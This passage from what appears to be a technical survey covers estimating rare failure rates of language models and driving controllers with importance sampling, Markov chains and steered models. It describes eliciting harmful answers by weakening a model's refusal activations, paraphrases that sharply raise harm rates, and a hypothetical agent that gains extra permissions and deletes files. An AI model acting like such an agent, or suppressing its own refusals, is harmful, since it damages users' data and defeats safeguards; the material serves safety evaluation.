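A second search aimed at B would help much more, though someone would first have to think of looking for B. If that search produced B half the time and the evaluator picked one of the two searches at random for each draw, a batch of 1,000 would give the correct 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of about 5%.

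### Training a search model

Yang and colleagues at Columbia Business School tested importance sampling on events whose true probabilities they could compute. In most of these events, a particular token appears. In one, GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, continues "Once upon a time" with text that includes "Sorceress" within 50 tokens, which has a probability of about 6 in 100,000.

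Their method, Iterative Unalignment, turns a copy of the model into the search distribution:

1. Draw 128 answers from the current search model.
2. Compute a training signal for each answer. For a single token, this is the average log-probability that the search model gives the token at each position, which guides training even if the token never appears.
3. Subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, computed over the whole vocabulary at each position.
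4. Adjust a small set of added weights to raise the result. Make the penalty stronger if the effective sample size is below a target, and weaker if it is above.
5. After 300 rounds, freeze the search model, draw new answers and compute the weighted estimate.

Yang and colleagues use effective sample size only to set the strength of the penalty. They state that observed weights can't guarantee coverage of failures nobody has observed.

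The true probabilities were estimated from ordinary answers. At each position in an answer, the model's output gives the exact probability that the target token comes next. Adding these probabilities up to the token's first appearance gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that the token appears in an answer. Every answer contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears. With about a million answers, the estimated standard error was around 1% even for events near 1 in a billion. Estimating the probability of such a rare event to within 10% by counting appearances would take about 100 billion answers.

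These reference values could have a milder version of the same blind spot. If a token occurred mostly after a phrase that the model writes once in 100 million answers, a sample of a million answers would probably not include the phrase, and the standard error wouldn't reflect the omission.

The tests covered 319 events: 246 single tokens, ten combinations of three tokens, and 63 cases in which a simple classifier scores a text's profanity above some threshold. Some tests used Gemma-2, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters, instead of GPT-2 Small.

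### How accurate the estimates were

Yang and colleagues measure error as the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the true probability, ignoring the sign, and report the 95th percentile over repeated runs. A reported value of 1 means that 95% of estimates were within a factor of ten of the true probability. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error.

Mean squared relative error, the more common measure, can make a bad search look good. An underestimate has a squared relative error of at most 1, while the rare huge overestimates that would reveal the problem may not occur in the test runs. For one very rare token, Yang and colleagues found that the estimates were too low and the most scattered, yet the improvement over direct sampling was largest by this measure.

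The table gives the number of draws needed to get within a factor of ten of the true probability μ in 95% of runs. Direct sampling needs about 3/μ draws, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Yang and colleagues calculated the direct-sampling numbers instead of running the samples. The last column includes the draws used to train the search model.

| Event, GPT-2 Small | True probability | Draws, direct sampling | Draws, trained search | Saving in draws | Saving in computing time |
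|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token within 50 (average of ten events) | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 84,000× | 949× |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order, within 10 | 1.2 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090× | 35× |
| The same three in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 196× | 11× |
| "the", "was", "people" in order, within 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,000 | 256 | 113× | 0.4× |
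| The same three in any order | 5 in 10,000 | 5,900 | 384 | 15× | 0.09× |

For the events in the first row, the trained search takes about 37 minutes of GPU time per event, compared with 25 days for direct sampling. For events as common as 1 in 10,000, training takes more GPU time than it saves. Combinations in any order are harder because the search has to cover all six orders, and neglecting one has the same effect as neglecting B.

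The trained search needed fewer draws than direct sampling in 230 of 235 single-token tests and 44 of 47 profanity tests. With 128 draws after training, the average 95th-percentile error on the 60 rarest GPT-2 events was 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15.

Accuracy within a factor of ten is a loose standard, since a search could meet it while missing 85% of the failure probability in every batch. Yang and colleagues also tested a factor of about 3, which a search could not meet if it always missed more than about two-thirds of the failure probability. Under this stricter standard, the average saving on the 50-token events in the first row stayed above 20,000×.

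Good coverage depended on how the search was trained. When the penalty was too weak, the search collapsed onto a few answers and the estimates became far too low. Training the search to imitate its own highest-scoring answers caused the same problem.

### When the training signal misses part of the event

When the event is the appearance of a single token, the training signal covers every way the event can happen, because each one includes that token. To test a looser match between training signal and event, Yang and colleagues trained one search to produce "connect" and used it on five events. Some were broader, such as the appearance of either "connect" or another token, and others were narrower, requiring further tokens in addition to "connect".

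The error was lowest when the event matched the signal. It rose when the event was narrower, because the search wasted draws on answers that didn't count, and when the event was broader, because the search undersampled some of the failures, as in the two-failure example. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a signal that gives all failures high scores, even if many harmless answers also score highly. They call the experiment preliminary, and it used only one search.

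### Markov chains

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample from a biased distribution without training a search model. They choose a numerical score φ and define

p_λ(y) = p(y) · exp(−λφ(y)) / Z(λ),

where λ sets the strength and direction of the bias and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To sample from this distribution, they use a Markov chain, a sequence in which each text is a modification of the one before. Each step cuts the current text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favors the desired scores. They run chains at several values of λ and combine them, estimating the unknown Z(λ) values at the same time. The method needs only the model's answers, so it can work on proprietary models.

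*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tested its method on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often a story about a rhinoceros becomes very hard to read. The chains reached reading scores well beyond those found by direct sampling with the same number of tokens. Many of the texts were one syllable repeated dozens of times, yet the model gave them a high probability. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million generations were enough to study texts with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion.

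Nobody has independent values for such small probabilities, so Dorman and colleagues checked their estimates by comparing half-length chains with full ones. Most estimates changed little, but some in the far tail changed by almost as much as their own value, and the researchers think these are probably right only to within an order of magnitude. The comparison can't reveal a group of texts that none of the chains reach.

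Yang and colleagues ran the same method on tokens of known probability, with about 1.4 times the computing budget of their own.

| Token, within 10 | True probability | Trained search | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.0 in 10,000 |
| "atten" | 11 in a million | 7.5 in a million | 7.4 in a million |
| "iminary" | 1.8 in a million | 2.4 in a million | 0 |
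| "sembly" | 118 in a billion | 94 in a billion | 0 |
| "soDeliveryDate" | 14 in a billion | 13 in a billion | 0 |

The chains never produced the three rarest tokens. Yang and colleagues argue that rewriting endings makes it hard to reach isolated failures. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the researchers used one fixed set of biases for all the tokens. The chains raised the frequency of "atten" only about sixfold, which suggests that the biases were too weak for anything much rarer. Still, an evaluator who gets a result of zero can at least tell that the search didn't work.

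### Steering half-written answers

Sequential Monte Carlo generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to compare them. It copies the partial answers that look likely to end in a failure, drops others, and adjusts the weights to compensate. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) uses a twisted version, in which trained functions score partial answers even though only the finished answer shows whether the event occurred.

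For a yes-or-no event, this training needs examples of the failure, which are hard to get when the failure is very rare. Yang and colleagues therefore tried a version without trained functions that looked two tokens ahead. On ten tokens with probabilities between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, it was on average 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling, because repeated copying had left too few distinct partial answers.

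Liu and colleagues' weighted-ensemble method limits this loss of variety by sorting partial answers into bins, using either a score or the model's internal activations. Each occupied bin gets about the same number of continuations, which share the bin's total probability equally. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the evaluator chooses the bins.

As in the two-failure example, an unbiased method can still give a wrong answer in almost every run. Suppose there are ten bins, and B starts from ordinary-looking text in the bin that holds nearly all the probability. That bin gets only a tenth of the continuations, so B appears about a tenth as often as in direct sampling. A 10% defensive mixture gives roughly the same protection.

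### Whether the results carry over to judged harm

Yang and colleagues show that a trained search can make an event millions of times more common and still give usable estimates, as long as the training signal covers the event. Coverage is much harder to establish for harmful behavior, because a model can explain how to make a weapon in many wordings, languages and levels of detail, and nobody has a score known to be high for all of them.

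For some failures, a necessary condition could serve as the signal. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. Training the search to produce delete commands would cover every version of that event. But if the evaluator cares about any data loss, the signal would miss cases where the agent overwrites the files instead.

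The shortcut for computing true probabilities doesn't carry over either, because it relies on the model's output giving the exact chance that the next token completes the event. A judge usually needs the whole answer, so the evaluator has to sample answers and count how often the event occurs. Angell and colleagues, who steer a model toward harmful answers, could check their estimates this way only down to about 1 in 10,000. Nobody can check the estimates for rarer events, where importance sampling saves the most work.

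As with direct sampling, the estimate includes the judge's mistakes. Importance sampling makes false alarms easier to correct, because the search produces plenty of flagged answers for people to review, and the evaluator can remove the wrongly flagged ones from the weighted sum. It helps much less with harmful answers that the judge misses, especially if the evaluator trained the search on the judge's scores.

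Changing the judge can also invalidate the search. Liu and colleagues point out that a search built for one definition of failure may cover another poorly, while their method can apply a new definition to its existing answers and remain unbiased. The new estimate may still be imprecise if few of those answers count as failures under the new definition.

Harmful answers are usually much longer than 50 tokens. The trained search did well at all three lengths that Yang and colleagues tried, but it needed about four times as many draws on Gemma-2 as on GPT-2 for ten-token events of similar rarity. When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning adds to the length. Angell and colleagues propose letting the judge read only the final answer while computing the weight over both the reasoning and the answer. The search must then cover the different lines of reasoning that lead to a harmful answer,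 and these may be thousands of tokens long.

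## Finding driving failures with weaker agents and bounding the ones missed

Researchers met these problems with learned controllers for cars and robots before they met them with chatbots. Failures of a well-trained controller are rare, and nobody has a formula for the conditions that cause them. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found that random testing could miss failures entirely, sometimes even with as much computing power as training had used. They proposed learning where to look from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which fail often:

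1. Collect the starting conditions and outcomes of the weaker agents' runs, many of which training has already produced.
2. Train a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions.
3. To find a failure of the final agent, score many possible starting conditions and run the agent on those with the highest predicted risk.
4. To estimate its failure rate, draw risky conditions more often than they would normally occur, then reweight the failures by importance sampling.

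Scoring takes little compute because it doesn't require a simulation. Uesato and colleagues compared the method with random testing on a simulated car and a simulated humanoid.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in episodes needed to find a failure | 198× | 3,100× |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
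| Reduction in episodes for the estimate | 15× | 34× |

DeepMind (2019), the lab behind the work, later summarized the gain as taking minutes instead of days. The method speeds up estimation much less than search, probably because a search can stop at the first failure it finds, while an estimate has to account for all of them.

The formula for the best search distribution gives some protection against a poor predictor. Let p(x) be the probability of starting conditions x and f(x) the chance that the agent fails from there. The variance of the estimate depends on the search distribution q through the sum Σ p(x)²f(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)·√f(x). The square root appears because the same start can end in success or failure. If the evaluator uses this formula with a predicted f(x) that is a million times too low for some conditions, the search undersamples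 those conditions by a factor of about 1,000, instead of the factor of a million that would apply without the square root.

### Failures that come with skill

Uesato and colleagues state that the method assumes the final agent fails in ways related, but not necessarily identical, to those of weaker agents. One humanoid agent did not fail when tested again on the conditions in which earlier versions had failed, so a predictor has to generalize from old failures to new conditions.

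Some of the final agent's failures never occur in weaker agents. Suppose that weak driving agents crash on sharp bends, which appear on 1 in 100 tracks, and that the final agent still crashes on 1 in 1,000 of the tracks with sharp bends. Suppose the final agent has also learned to drive very fast. On 1 in 1,000 tracks, a long straight lets it reach a speed at which it can't stop in time, and it crashes on 1 in 20 of these tracks. The weak agents never drove fast enough to crash this way, so the predictor rates long straights as safe.

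Bends contribute 1 crash per 100,000 episodes and straights 5. A search that tests almost only bends gives an estimate of 1 in 100,000, which is one sixth of the true rate. Random testing would need 60,000 episodes for a 95% chance of at least one crash on a straight. A fast simulator can run that many, and Uesato and colleagues' agents failed often enough for direct sampling to check the estimates. Uesato and colleagues raise the problem of coverage themselves.

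The same assumption returns when researchers use less safe variants of a language model to search for failures of the original.

### Dominating points

Simulated driving tests often describe traffic with random numbers, such as the speed of the car ahead, and take their distribution from recorded driving. If the distribution is normal, the probability of a failure region depends mostly on its most likely points. A dominating point is the most likely point in a separate part of the failure region. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) defines the term more strictly, so that a single connected region can have several dominating points if its shape is irregular, while a convex region (one without dents or holes) has only one.

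Importance sampling often centers the search distribution on a dominating point. Suppose x measures how sharply a neighboring car swerves, with positive values to the right and negative to the left, and follows a standard normal distribution. The tested car crashes if x is above 4 or below −3.8. Right swerves cause 3.2 crashes per 100,000 tests and left swerves 7.2, for a total of 10.4.

An evaluator who knows only about the crash at 4 centers the search there. About half the draws produce a crash, and 10,000 draws give an estimate of 3.2 in 100,000 with a relative standard error of 2%. The chance that any of the 10,000 draws falls below −3.8, where the other crash occurs, is about 3 in 100 billion. So the estimate is less than a third of the true value in practically every batch, as in the earlier example where the search missed one of two failures.

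*Flow to Rare Events* (2024), which trains a neural network to generate risky traffic situations, treats the choice of search distribution as affecting only the number of samples required. That is correct in theory, but in the swerve example the evaluator would need about a quadrillion samples to have a good chance of seeing one left swerve.

### When a missed point is harmless

Missing a dominating point doesn't always matter. If left swerves caused a crash only below −5, they would add less than 1% to the crash probability, and an estimate from the right side alone would be close enough. But any such swerve in the sample would have a weight of over a trillion, so by the variance formula, the search would still need more than a quadrillion draws to bring the standard error down to the size of the probability.

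*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, by Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), argues that variance is too strict a criterion for this reason. Its alternative criterion is whether the estimate will probably be close to the true value at a realistic sample size. For a standard class of problems, they prove that a search using only the most significant dominating points meets this criterion as the event becomes ever rarer. This matters when a problem has many inputs and finding every dominating point would take too long.

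The result holds in a limit, and real failure probabilities can be far from that limit. With a left boundary at −4.2, the evaluator would miss 30% of the crash probability. The evaluator must also know which point is most significant, and in the original example the search found the wrong one. Bai and colleagues offer their criterion as a complement to the older ones, which they consider safer when the evaluator can find all the points.

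An algorithm can locate all of them when the failure region has a known formula. Bai and colleagues study failures in which the output of a neural network or random forest exceeds a threshold. Their algorithm finds the most likely failing input, excludes everything beyond the boundary plane at that point, and searches what remains. It repeats this until no failing input is left, then samples from a mixture of distributions centered on the points it found. For the types of network they consider, the output consists of flat pieces, so optimization software can search it exhaustively and prove that no point is missing.

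### Bounding the failure region from outside

A driving simulator has no such formula. An evaluator can train a network to separate crashes from safe runs and then search the network, but it will misclassify some conditions, and a crash region that it labels safe drops out of the estimate. Arief, Bai and colleagues, in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black Box Systems*, warn that this kind of problem can cause dangerous underestimates that diagnostics don't detect. Their remedy, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), deliberately makes the learned region too large:

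1. Run the simulator on a first set of conditions and label each run as safe or failed.
2. Train a network to recognize failures, and set its threshold low enough that the flagged region contains every place where a failure could still be.
3. Find all the dominating points of the flagged region.
4. Estimate the flagged region's probability by importance sampling.

Since the flagged region contains the whole failure region, its probability is an upper bound on the failure probability. Importance sampling adds some random error, but it can no longer miss a region without warning, because the evaluator has a formula for the region being sampled. The method guarantees an accurate estimate of the bound rather than of the failure probability itself, which Arief and colleagues call a relaxed efficiency certificate. They demonstrate the method on numerical examples that include safety tests of a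 driving algorithm.

The second step needs a way to rule out failures under untested conditions. Deep-PrAE relies on a condition called orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if the system fails under some conditions, it must also fail whenever every input is at least as severe. A single safe run then proves that the system is also safe under any conditions where no input is more severe.

Suppose a test varies how hard the car ahead brakes and how close it is, with both inputs scaled to standard normal distributions. The tested car crashes if the inputs add up to 6 or more, which has a probability of 1.1 in 100,000. The evaluator doesn't know this rule but has seen safe runs at several points where the inputs add up to 5.9.

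| Safe runs | Upper bound on crashes per 100,000 tests |
|---|---|
| 1, at (2.95, 2.95) | 320 |
| 3, adding (1, 4.9) and (4.9, 1) | 50 |
| 11, evenly spaced from (0.45, 5.45) to (5.45, 0.45) | 3.5 |

Eleven well-placed runs thus give a bound that direct sampling would need about 85,000 crash-free runs to match. This bound also holds with certainty if the condition is true and the input distribution is right.

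The advantage shrinks quickly as inputs are added. With 15 inputs and the same crash probability, one equally well-placed safe run gives an upper bound of about 90%, compared with 0.32% for two inputs. Tracing the boundary closely in 15 dimensions would take an enormous number of runs.

The monotonicity condition can also be false. Suppose the car's emergency brake activates only when the car ahead brakes hard. The car may then stop safely when the car ahead brakes very hard but crash when it brakes moderately. The evaluator would wrongly infer from the safe run that the moderate case is safe, and the upper bound could be far too low. If the simulator is deterministic, one crash in milder conditions than those of a safe run refutes monotonicity. No number of consistent runs can confirm it everywhere, so the evaluator has to argue for it from how the system works.

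### Guarantees since 2025

Recent work on importance sampling gives stronger guarantees under different assumptions about where failures lie. Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026), in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, study failure regions that have a single most likely point under a normal distribution. Their method fits a curved surface to the region's boundary near that point. It draws a share w of the samples beyond the surface and the rest short of it, to catch failures that the fitted surface wrongly excludes. If the fit is perfect, the average squared relative error of N samples is about (1/w − 1)/N, so 100 samples with w = 0.9 would have a typical error of about 3%. The full bound includes the effect of an imperfect fit and grows only moderately with the number of inputs.

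The method therefore deals with failures missed near the known point, but its error bound assumes that almost all the failure probability is near that point. The swerve example violates this assumption. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) notes that approximation methods in engineering can be inaccurate when there are several most likely failure points. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) approximates the failure region using a model that takes less computation than the simulator. The approximated region resembles the learned region in Deep-PrAE, but its purpose is to choose where to sample.

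*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with exploration to certify that a control system is safe from a given set of starting states. Its guarantee holds for a finite number of samples and uses an empirical Bernstein inequality, which limits the error of an average using the observed variance and the largest value any term could take. In the standard form of the inequality, at 95% confidence, the term for the largest value adds about 8.6b/N to the upper limit, where N is the number of samples and b is the largest possible importance weight of a failure.

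The bound is looser when the evaluator is less certain how well the search covers failures. If the evaluator knows that the search draws every failure at least 100 times as often as normal, b is 0.01, and 10,000 samples add less than 1 in 100,000 to the bound. If the only guarantee is that 10% of the samples are ordinary, b is 10 and the same 10,000 samples add 0.86%, much worse than the 0.03% limit from 10,000 ordinary tests without a failure. The paper reports needing fewer samples than a standard binomial calculation on its benchmarks, but this kind of gain depends on keeping the possible weights small throughout the failure region.

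For ordinary software, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) divides a program's possible inputs into parts, bounds the failure rate in each, and estimates how much probability each part holds. The estimated shares must add up to 1, so the probability of an untested part must still be counted. The paper also points out that rare-event methods usually produce an estimate or an approximate confidence interval. To serve as a certificate, this output needs an error bound that holds for a finite sample and remains valid whenever the evaluator decides to stop.

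### Whether language has a similar structure

Prompts have no natural scale of severity. A model may refuse a blunt request for dangerous instructions but answer a vaguer one, which is the same problem as with the emergency brake. A safe answer to one prompt therefore proves little about milder prompts.

An evaluator can impose a numerical scale, as the RARETRAP recipe does by turning 200 normally distributed numbers into a prompt. Failures then formally have a most likely point. But a small change in the numbers can swap one token for another and completely change the answer, so the failure region may consist of a vast number of scattered pieces, each with its own dominating point. Nothing suggests that increasing all 200 numbers would make a failure more likely.

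The hidden states of a language model may offer more structure. *SCARCE* scores each prompt by how close its internal representation is to those of known failures. It requires the share of failures to increase with the score, a weaker, statistical form of monotonicity. A low score doesn't prove that a prompt is safe, so the scores can't support an outer bound like Deep-PrAE's. Unlike that bound, the guarantee in *SCARCE* limits how far the estimate can rise above the true probability, not how far it can fall below it. A jailbreak with a representation unlike those of known failures could therefore cause a large underestimate without violating the guarantee.

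Outer bounds are easier to obtain for an agent's actions than for its prompts. Suppose the software around an agent allows it to delete files only through one command. The probability that the agent issues this command is then an upper bound on the probability that it wrongly deletes a file, whatever prompt or reasoning led to it. The trained searches of Yang and colleagues estimate the probability of short, exactly defined outputs such as this command. The bound is loose if the command has many legitimate uses. If an agent correctly deletes files in one job out of ten, the upper bound is at least 10%. A tighter bound requires a narrower condition, such as a delete command aimed at a protected folder. The software must also block every other way of deleting a file, which engineers can check by inspecting its permissions instead of sampling the model.

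## Estimating harmful answers with a steered model

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of harmful answers, with a less safe version of the tested model as the search distribution. Each estimate is the elicitation probability of one fixed request.

### Asking the same thing 10,000 times

Their repeated-sampling test, mentioned earlier, used 313 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The table gives the results for all five models.

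| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 | No harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 82.1% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 answers per request, it failed on more.

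*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also finds that repeated sampling exposes failures that don't appear in a single answer. It concludes that a moderate number of samples is often enough to reveal most of the harmful behavior that is practical to observe. Whether that number is enough depends on how rare the failures are that the evaluator cares about. A request with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 has only a 1% chance of producing a failure in 100 answers. Angell and colleagues saw the counts keep rising for all five models as they sampled more answers.

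### Staying close to the original model

Steering changes a model's behavior by shifting its internal activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the next token. Angell and colleagues weaken a pattern of activations associated with refusing. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but they resemble the original model's answers less, which makes the importance weights more uneven.

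Two adjustments bring the search distribution closer to the original model's. Mixing draws each token from a blend of the two models' probabilities, with a share α from the original model. Switching has the steered model write the opening of the answer and the original model write the rest.

Mixing guarantees that the search can produce every answer the original model can. If the original gives a token probability p, the blend gives it at least αp, so the ratio of the two probabilities is at most 1/α. But an answer's weight is the product of these ratios over all its tokens. For T mixed tokens, the limit is therefore

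weight ≤ (1/α)^T.

With α = 0.5 and 20 mixed tokens, the weight can reach about a million. The defensive mixture described earlier has a much tighter limit because it picks one model for the whole answer, which keeps every weight below 1/α, or 2 in this case. Mixing by token picks a model at random before each token, so an answer that only the original model would write can appear only if the original is picked 20 times in a row.

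Most answers stay far below the limit, because the two models give many tokens similar probabilities. If only three of an answer's tokens have almost no probability under the steered model, those three multiply its weight by about 8. Switching to the original model also limits the weight, since tokens written after the switch have a ratio of exactly 1 and don't add to the exponent, but the original model may go back to refusing.

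A kind of failure that the steered model rarely produces can still be missing from every realistic batch. Suppose the original model sometimes opens with a long refusal and then gives the harmful information anyway. Steering away from refusal could make these answers much rarer, even as other harmful answers become common.

### Tuning on the failures already found

The search has three main settings: the strength of the steering, the mixing share and the switching point. To choose them, Angell and colleagues draw answers using randomly chosen settings and have the judge label them. They then pick the setting φ that minimizes

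−(1/k) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ) log q_φ(xᵢ),

where k is the number of answers, w is an answer's importance weight, h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and q_φ(x) is the probability of answer x under setting φ. Harmless answers drop out of the sum. The chosen setting is the one that gives the highest weighted log-probability to the harmful answers already found.

This procedure is circular, because a kind of failure missing from the tuning sample has no effect on the choice. In the earlier example with failures A and B, a tuning sample containing only A would lead to choosing the lopsided search that almost never produces B. Trying many settings makes this less likely, but every setting shifts the model along the same direction. If some failures are unrelated to that direction, no setting makes them common.

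Yang and colleagues object that finding harmful answers to tune on can itself be a rare-event problem. Steering makes them easier to find for requests that the model normally refuses, because randomly steered versions of the model fail more often than the original.

Angell and colleagues also use a tenth of the requests, about 31, to choose a single setting for all 313. Their formula omits a factor of one over the request's failure probability, which makes no difference when tuning for a single request. But averaging the formula as printed over several requests gives a request with a 10% failure probability 1,000 times as much influence as one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the requests with the rarest failures have little effect on the chosen setting.

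For every model, the tuned setting had the lowest mean squared error of the settings compared. But errors on common failures dominate this measure too.

### What the comparison with direct sampling covers

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched estimates from 10,000 direct samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, while 500 direct samples would include no failures 95% of the time. The researchers also tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, with 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

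The comparison on harmful requests leaves out every request with no failure in the 10,000 direct samples. Going by the table above, that removes about a quarter of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B, 73% for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. The comparison therefore tests the method least on the safest models, where evaluators need it most.

The remaining requests provide only a weak check near the bottom of the range. One failure in 10,000 samples gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000, so two estimates that differ by a factor of 200 could both fall within that interval. The exclusion also biases the comparison. A request with a true failure probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being kept, and if it is, its direct estimate is at least ten times too high.

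The comparison also sets a floor of 1 in 1,000,000, raising any lower estimate to that value. If a direct sample of 500 answers contains no failures and the reference value is 1 in 10,000, the estimate counts as 100 times too low. With a floor of 1 in 100,000, it would count as 10 times too low. Part of direct sampling's apparent disadvantage on a logarithmic scale therefore comes from the choice of floor.

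An independent test gave less favorable results. Liu and colleagues ran the steered search on Llama-3.1-8B with a budget of 1,024 samples and compared the average estimate from five runs with the estimate from 10,000 direct samples.

| Type of request | Failure rate, direct sampling | Estimate from steered search | Share of the search's answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
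| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.39% |

The search produced failures about as rarely as the original model did, so reweighting could help little. In the first two rows, 1,024 direct samples would contain about 27 and 39 failures on average, while the search's failures had effective sample sizes of about 6 and 5. Liu and colleagues tested the search as a competitor to their own method, on a few requests and with a small budget, so a better-tuned search might do well on the same requests. The result still suggests that the 10- to 20-fold saving depends heavily on tuning.

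They also tried the steered search on a small story-writing model, where a toxic story had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. This time 45% of the search's stories were toxic, and the effective sample size was about 750. Yet over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, compared with a theoretical 2.9 in 100,000 for direct sampling with the same number of samples. Forty runs give only a rough estimate of this spread, but single runs were clearly unreliable despite the high share of toxic stories and the healthy effective sample size.

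### Estimates with nothing to check them

For the request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of failure is 5 in a trillion. Confirming an upper limit that low by direct sampling would take 600 billion samples without a failure. If the 10,000 direct samples for this request contained no failure, they show only that the probability is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 60 million times the estimate.

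The estimate is the sum of the original model's probabilities for the harmful answers that the steered model happened to write. It leaves out all other harmful answers. If the steered model missed just one kind of harmful answer, with a probability of one in a billion under the original model, the true rate would be 200 times higher than the estimate.

For the same request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero. Either the judge flagged none of the search's answers, or the flagged answers had weights too small to affect the reported estimate. An evaluator shouldn't read that zero as evidence of safety, because the samples came from the search and the 3/n rule applies only to samples from the original model.

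### How judge errors limit the estimate

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the judge carry over into their estimates, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge doesn't recognize. The effect of ordinary errors is easy to calculate. Let θ be the true failure rate, s the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate, as given in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), is

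m = θs + (1 − θ)f.

A judge that misses half of all harmful answers at most halves the estimate, however rare the failure, but false alarms can inflate it by any factor if the failure is rare enough. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) gives an example in which the true rate is 0.1% and a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items. The measured rate is then 0.19%, and about half of the flagged items are false alarms. At a true rate of one in a million, a judge with one false alarm per 10,000 answers would give an estimate about 100 times too high.

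An evaluator who knows s and f can solve the formula for θ:

θ = (m − f)/(s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this correction and adds a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty about the judge. For rare failures, the evaluator must know f very precisely. Showing that f is below one in a million would take about three million answers that people have confirmed are harmless, with no false alarms from the judge. The judge's error rates may also differ between the steered model's answers and the original model's.

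This casts further doubt on the figure of 5 in a trillion. The estimator targets the probability that the judge flags an answer, including false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged even one in a billion of Phi-4's ordinary refusals, that probability would be at least 200 times the estimate. So either the judge almost never makes this mistake on this request, or the search missed the wrongly flagged refusals and the estimate is too low. The search could easily miss them, because steering makes refusals rarer.

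Repeated sampling also compounds false alarms. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their three judges counted a success. With 100 answers per request, a judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, while a language model that assessed the content counted half. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, and a judge that only checks for refusal phrases can count such answers as successes.

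A search built for one definition of failure may cover another poorly, which can make estimates too low. In Liu and colleagues' story test, a steered search tuned for highly toxic stories about a rhinoceros gave an estimate within 3% of the reference value. When they lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples, the estimate was 58% too low.

### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues found that the Grok-3 paraphrases described earlier could change an estimate by several orders of magnitude. The table shows the estimates for a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes.

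| Model | Original wording | Riskiest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.9 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.13 in a million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

The high estimates are easy to check by direct sampling. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 new answers to the original wording and 100 to the riskiest paraphrase. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the paraphrase for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These counts don't depend on the steered model's coverage, so they are good evidence that wording matters and that the method can identify risky wordings.

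The size of the change is less certain when the original estimate is tiny. For the request about gender put to Phi-4, the riskiest paraphrase raised the estimate by a factor of 300 million, to 1.5 in 1,000. If the true probability for the original wording is as high as 3 in 10,000, the factor is only five.

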